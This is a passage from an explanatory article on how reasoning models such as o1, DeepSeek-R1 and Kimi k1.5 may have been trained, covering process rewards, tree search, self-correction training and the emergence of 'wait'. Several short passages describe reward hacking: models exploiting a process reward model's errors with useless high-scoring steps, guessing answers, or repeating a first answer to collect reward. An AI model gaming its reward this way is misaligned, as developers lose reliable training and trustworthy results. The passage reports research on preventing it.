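DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping PRMs. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a PRM's mistakes, and retraining the PRM to stop this takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek did find PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not good enough to justify the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

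The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains how a model can exploit the PRM. The usual approach values each step by adding up the rewards that follow it, so errors in the PRM's scores add up too. If a useless kind of step gets a high score by mistake, the model can increase its total reward by writing it.

DeepSeek was in a good position to judge process rewards. Peiyi Wang, who had introduced rollout labels in *Math-Shepherd*, was a core contributor to R1. In the DeepSeekMath experiments a year earlier, which used a model with 1.3 billion parameters, rewarding individual steps had worked better than rewarding only outcomes. That suggests the problem was scaling process rewards up rather than the basic idea.

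For tree search, DeepSeek followed the expert iteration loop closely. It prompted the model to divide its reasoning into tagged steps, then used MCTS to find answers to a set of questions. A pretrained value model, which estimates how likely a partial answer is to succeed, guided the search. DeepSeek trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

The size of the search space was one obstacle. A chess player chooses among a few dozen moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each point, but then the search could get stuck among mediocre solutions. With a limit of five, a good next step that appears in one sample out of ten will be missing 59% of the time, and searching further down the tree can't recover it.

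The other obstacle was the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search finds. DeepSeek couldn't train one accurate enough for repeated rounds to keep improving the language model. Long chains of thought make success harder to predict, because a model that often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier gives few early clues about the outcome.

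DeepSeek found a related weakness when it compared GRPO with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a value model alongside the language model. At its usual setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics benchmark, but it did nearly as well after DeepSeek changed the setting so that PPO relied less on predictions made partway through an answer.

DeepSeek reported these failures without scores and said they do not imply that the approaches can't produce effective reasoning models. It also found that MCTS with a pretrained value model can improve answers at test time. But it failed to use the search to improve the model itself over repeated rounds, the method that made AlphaZero so powerful.

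### Kimi k1.5 and the argument against a value model

Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, without MCTS, value functions or process reward models. In Moonshot's comparison, it scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 74.4%. The difference is less than one problem in thirty, but the result showed that a second laboratory could match o1 without those methods.

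Leaving out the value model saved compute, but Moonshot also suspected that a value model would discourage useful practice at recovering from errors. Suppose the model can continue a chain in two ways, one leading straight to the answer and one containing an error. Even a perfect value model would rate the erroneous step lower, so training would discourage it. But if the model takes that step, corrects the error and still reaches the answer, a reward that depends only on the final answer gives the whole recovery full credit. This hypothesis fits the behaviour that had impressed people in o1's sample chains, which include many wrong turns.

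A model rewarded only for its answers can still get the reward with bad reasoning. Moonshot dealt with this mainly through its choice of questions. It left out multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, and removed general questions whose answers a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. It used a learned judge only to decide whether a final answer matched a reference answer that might be written differently.

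### A cheaper kind of process reward

Not everyone thought PRMs had failed for good. According to thezvi's review of R1, Lifan Yuan thought the problems could be solved. Yuan was a leader of the project behind PRIME, the method in the paper by Cui and colleagues. The group had released its code in early January 2025, before R1 came out.

PRIME gets a score for every token without any labels for steps. It starts with two copies of a language model, freezes one as a reference, and trains the other to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The score for each token is

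r(y_t) = β log [ π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ]

where π_φ is the probability the trained copy gives the token, π_ref is the probability from the reference copy, and β is a scaling constant. The scores of all the tokens add up to the score of the answer. Training raises that total for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones, and the token scores come out as a by-product. With β = 1, a token that the trained copy finds twice as likely as the reference does scores +0.69, and one it finds half as likely scores −0.69.

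This partly answers each of DeepSeek's objections. Nobody has to define a step, the only labels are the outcomes that training needs anyway, and the PRM can learn from every new batch of answers, which makes it harder to exploit. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the underlying idea, also reported that adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* gave no further improvement.

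Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a 7-billion-parameter model and found training 2.5 times as efficient as with outcome rewards alone. After 240 steps, the model averaged 41.0% across seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 36.9% with outcome rewards, though the two tied on the AIME. The gain is substantial, but the training run was short. R1-Zero, a model nearly a hundred times larger, trained for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek's complaints were about what happens at scale. Interest in the approach has continued, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) treats PRMs that need no step labels as one of three main types.

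### Where guidance has worked

Tree search has done best where a computer can check every step. The slides quote Google DeepMind's description of AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software rejects any invalid step. AlphaProof trains its language model on each proof it finds, as in AlphaZero. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Lean removes two of the difficulties that DeepSeek met in ordinary language, because it defines what a step is and checks whether each one is valid.

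Learned judges came back into use for proofs in ordinary language, which have no final answer to match. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, used a verifier trained to find flaws in a proof and grade it. A second judge checked that the flaws were real, and DeepSeek used the grades to reward the model that wrote the proofs. DeepSeek also kept improving the verifier as the proofs got harder to judge, the kind of retraining it had considered too much trouble for R1. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Its verifier rewards the reasoning as well as the result, but it grades whole proofs, so it isn't a PRM in the talk's sense.

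Sampling several chains at test time has remained useful even for models that reason at length. A majority vote raised R1 from 79.8% to 86.7% on the 2024 AIME. A majority vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%, so sampling several chains adds to long reasoning but doesn't replace it. Moonshot later built parallel sampling into Kimi K2 Thinking. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, its "heavy" mode runs eight independent lines of reasoning and combines their outputs, at eight times the usual cost.

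By 2026 this had become an ordinary way to use compute. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at that year's ICML machine learning conference, Brown listed longer chains of thought, scaffolds (software built around a model) and multi-agent methods as ways to improve performance with more inference. Researchers also still use trees in training. *TreeRL* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with tree search by the model being trained, and work on tree-structured training continued in September 2026 with *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026).

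## Learning to correct: training on mistakes and their repair

Learning to Correct, the fourth suspect, trains a model on failed chains of thought and the repairs that a search found for them. This would train the model directly to backtrack, as o1 does in its sample chains, whereas guess and check reinforces backtracking only when the model happens to do it.

Rush and Ritter came to the idea by asking what exploration looks like in language. A game program explores by trying other moves, but a language model has almost unlimited "moves", so they suggested that it should explore to learn strategies, such as noticing an error and going back.

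### Pairing a failed chain with a repair

The talk took its basic set-up from Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*. They sampled many solutions to each problem and paired worse ones with better ones. Among the possible corrections y′ for a solution y, they chose each with a probability proportional to

exp( α [v(y′) − v(y)] + β s(y, y′) )

where v measures quality, s measures similarity, and α and β set the weight of each. If v only records right or wrong, every correction is an equal improvement and similarity alone decides.

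Suppose a chain for the fruit-basket question has 36 pieces in the fourth basket and a total of 150. A good chain to pair it with for training differs only in that line, with 32 pieces and therefore a total of 146. A chain that subtracts 6 from 152 is also correct, but it shares almost nothing with the failed attempt, so that pair would teach a model to start again rather than repair the mistake.

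Welleck and colleagues trained a separate model as the corrector. On school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 8.57% to 21.26%. When they let it change only the wrong solutions, accuracy reached 24.22%, which means the corrector had been spoiling about a third of the solutions that were already right.

Rush and Ritter named two difficulties with training a model to correct itself. One is collapse, in which the model learns to ignore the failed attempt and just write a good answer. The other is distribution shift, in which the mistakes in the training examples differ from the model's own. The slides cite a different paper for both, but *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had just analysed them under nearly the same names.

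### SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked a Gemini model to solve each problem twice. Before the second attempt, a prompt warned that there might be an error but didn't reveal whether there was one. These are their results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with the last two columns as shares of all problems:

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
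|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on failed and correct pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs with both answers correct | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The third row shows complete collapse, since the second attempt never changed the outcome. A separate test showed distribution shift. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

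Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the shift, because the model always trains on the mistakes it currently makes. But it doesn't prevent collapse. A model can earn the full reward either by learning to improve its first answer or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and ordinary training drifted towards repetition.

SCoRe, their method, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises any drift of the first attempt from the original model, so the model can't raise its score by perfecting its opening answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

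bonus = α (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, the bonus is +2 for correcting a wrong answer, −2 for spoiling a right one, and 0 if the outcome is unchanged. The total reward over both attempts would then be 3 for a repair but only 2 for two correct answers, which might train a model to get the first attempt wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

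Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point gain in self-correction. The model's second attempt had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Most of the gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems spoiled this way fell by 14.4 points, while the share repaired rose by only 1.2, although there were fewer wrong answers left to repair. The coding results looked better. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

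Removing the first stage of SCoRe's training cut the gain between attempts on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the second stage's bonus cut it to 2.6. But SCoRe trained the model to correct itself only once, in response to a prompt, whereas o1 changes course within one chain of thought without any prompting.

### Writing a search out as text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) came closer to that behaviour. They ran an ordinary search program on a puzzle, recorded everything it tried as one long text, and trained a language model to write such texts.

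The puzzle was Countdown, in which the player combines some numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Take 3, 5 and 9 with a target of 24. A search might go like this:

> The numbers are 3, 5 and 9, and the target is 24. Try 9 − 5 = 4, which leaves 3 and 4. Try 4 × 3 = 12, which is not 24. Go back to 3, 5 and 9. Try 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 9 and 15. Try 15 + 9 = 24, which is the target.

On a tree, 9 − 5 and 3 × 5 are two branches from the same starting point. In the text they come one after the other, and the words "go back" mark the return up the tree. A conventional training example would contain only 3 × 5 = 15 and 15 + 9 = 24, so a model would get no examples of leaving a dead end. In the talk's notation, the search text is a chain z′, longer than the shortest correct chain z*, and the model trains on z′.

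Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches on puzzles with four numbers, using twelve strategies of varying quality. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the text of these searches, and a second model of the same size on the shortest solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. The search-trained model solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the second model, even though it had seen far fewer correct solutions. It also wrote much longer answers, so the result reflects greater use of test-time compute as well as learning from mistakes.

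Further training on the model's own successes added about five points, and a reinforcement learning method added about six. The improved models solved around 36% of a set of training puzzles that the search program had failed to solve when it produced the data. That figure slightly overstates their improvement over the program, because another of the twelve strategies might have solved the same puzzle. The models solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the twelve could solve. Though small, this result suggests that learning to imitate a search can be a first step toward outperforming it.

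Countdown is convenient because a simple program can search for solutions. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledged that many problems have no such program. To apply the idea to competition mathematics, OpenAI would have needed another source of examples of mistakes and corrections, perhaps a tree search guided by a language model, which has its own difficulties.

### How the theory stood in late 2024

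Rush and Ritter said that Learning to Correct teaches a model to correct and plan, and leaves a single model at test time. They listed complex training and limited empirical evidence as drawbacks. But according to Deciphr AI's notes, Rush said that "a lot of experts I talked to were convinced" that something like it was behind o1. The experts he thanked include Kumar, Gandhi and Welleck, whose own research explored similar approaches.

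Researchers led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already tried to build such a model. The first part of their O1 Replication Journey, published in October 2024, proposed "journey learning", which means training on the whole path to a solution, including errors, reflection and backtracking, instead of on a shortcut to the answer. A model trained this way on 327 samples scored about 8 points higher on a 500-problem subset of MATH than one trained on shortcuts. The gain was encouraging for so little data, but the comparison was between two kinds of fine-tuning, and the model's results were far below o1's. In the second part, a month later, the group turned to distillation, fine-tuning a model on long solutions obtained from OpenAI's models. Distillation can copy o1's way of writing, but it doesn't reveal how OpenAI produced it.

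### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's R1-Zero then began to reflect and backtrack without any examples of repair. Its rewards depended only on the final answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* shows the model, partway through training, interrupting its work on an equation with nested square roots: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then goes back over the problem from the start. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for the researchers as well.

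DeepSeek also counted uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found they grew five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

The counts are weaker evidence than the passage. The list includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses, and the answers were growing longer throughout, which alone would raise a raw count. The jump in "wait" also came near step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length.

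Longer answers don't necessarily mean more reflection either. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that GRPO divides the effect of each answer by its length. Each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. When they removed the division, wrong answers grew less and accuracy held up.

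### What the base model could already do

Liu and colleagues also questioned whether reinforcement learning had created the reflection. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting point, and found that it already reflected a fair amount. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

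This is less surprising given DeepSeek's report that its pretraining data included a good deal of mathematics and code, and so a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some people write down their mistakes as they work through a problem, so a large enough sample of the web will include them.

Gandhi and Goodman, who had both worked on Stream of Search, returned to Countdown with other colleagues to test how much a model's starting behaviour matters. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), they gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same reinforcement learning. Qwen, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved much more than Llama. They then fine-tuned both models on a few kinds of Countdown solution before the reinforcement learning. Both improved substantially when the solutions contained backtracking. Extra tokens without any such behaviour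 didn't help, so length alone wasn't the cause.

Priming Llama with wrong solutions that showed the right habits also worked. This partly supports the fourth suspect, since examples of backtracking can make reinforcement learning succeed where it would otherwise stall. But it weakens the case for the compute-intensive search for a *successful* correction, which may be unnecessary because rewarding correct answers can later teach the model to reach them.

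The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that hardly ever wrote the word, accuracy on MATH rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of them "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that had lacked the word began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

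The OLMo-3 model family has published checkpoints from every training stage, which made it possible to date the arrival of "Wait". The word was nearly absent after the main pretraining and appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after a later stage that included thinking traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to over 12.

Reinforcement learning also changed how OLMo-3 used the word "wait". Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into half-finished solutions. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. In a small blind check of 60 sentences, people judged that genuine revisions had risen from 1.3% of the text to 15.9%. OLMo-3 had already learned to use "wait" before reinforcement learning, but the training made the word a better sign of an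 error and probably made real corrections more common.

This is strong evidence about a word but weaker evidence about the behaviour, because a model can correct itself without announcing it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1 in which the model did this. Kou and colleagues also tested only models much smaller than R1-Zero. Some of their runs lasted 400 steps, while R1-Zero needed thousands before "wait" became common. The most likely explanation is that R1-Zero's base model backtracked occasionally, and long training on outcome rewards made it do so regularly.

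### Examples as a warm-up

Training for both R1 and Kimi k1.5 began with imitating some long chains of thought, so both used part of the fourth suspect, learning to correct. DeepSeek called its examples cold-start data. It sampled several chains from R1-Zero for each of a few thousand questions and kept those that were readable and had the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.

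DeepSeek's main motive was to improve the user's experience. R1-Zero mixed languages and tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, and DeepSeek thought people would prefer a model that reasons as "I". *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style of R1's reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence. The examples carried over much of the ability as well as the style. After this fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, well above R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6%. The next round of reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%.

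Moonshot's warm-up for Kimi k1.5 was closer to the approach described in the talk. It used prompts to produce a small set of verified long chains of thought that showed planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration, nearly the same behaviours that Rush and Ritter had identified in o1's samples. But neither company described pairing failed chains with repairs or giving extra reward for correction. They used examples to start the behaviour, then relied on rewards for correct answers.
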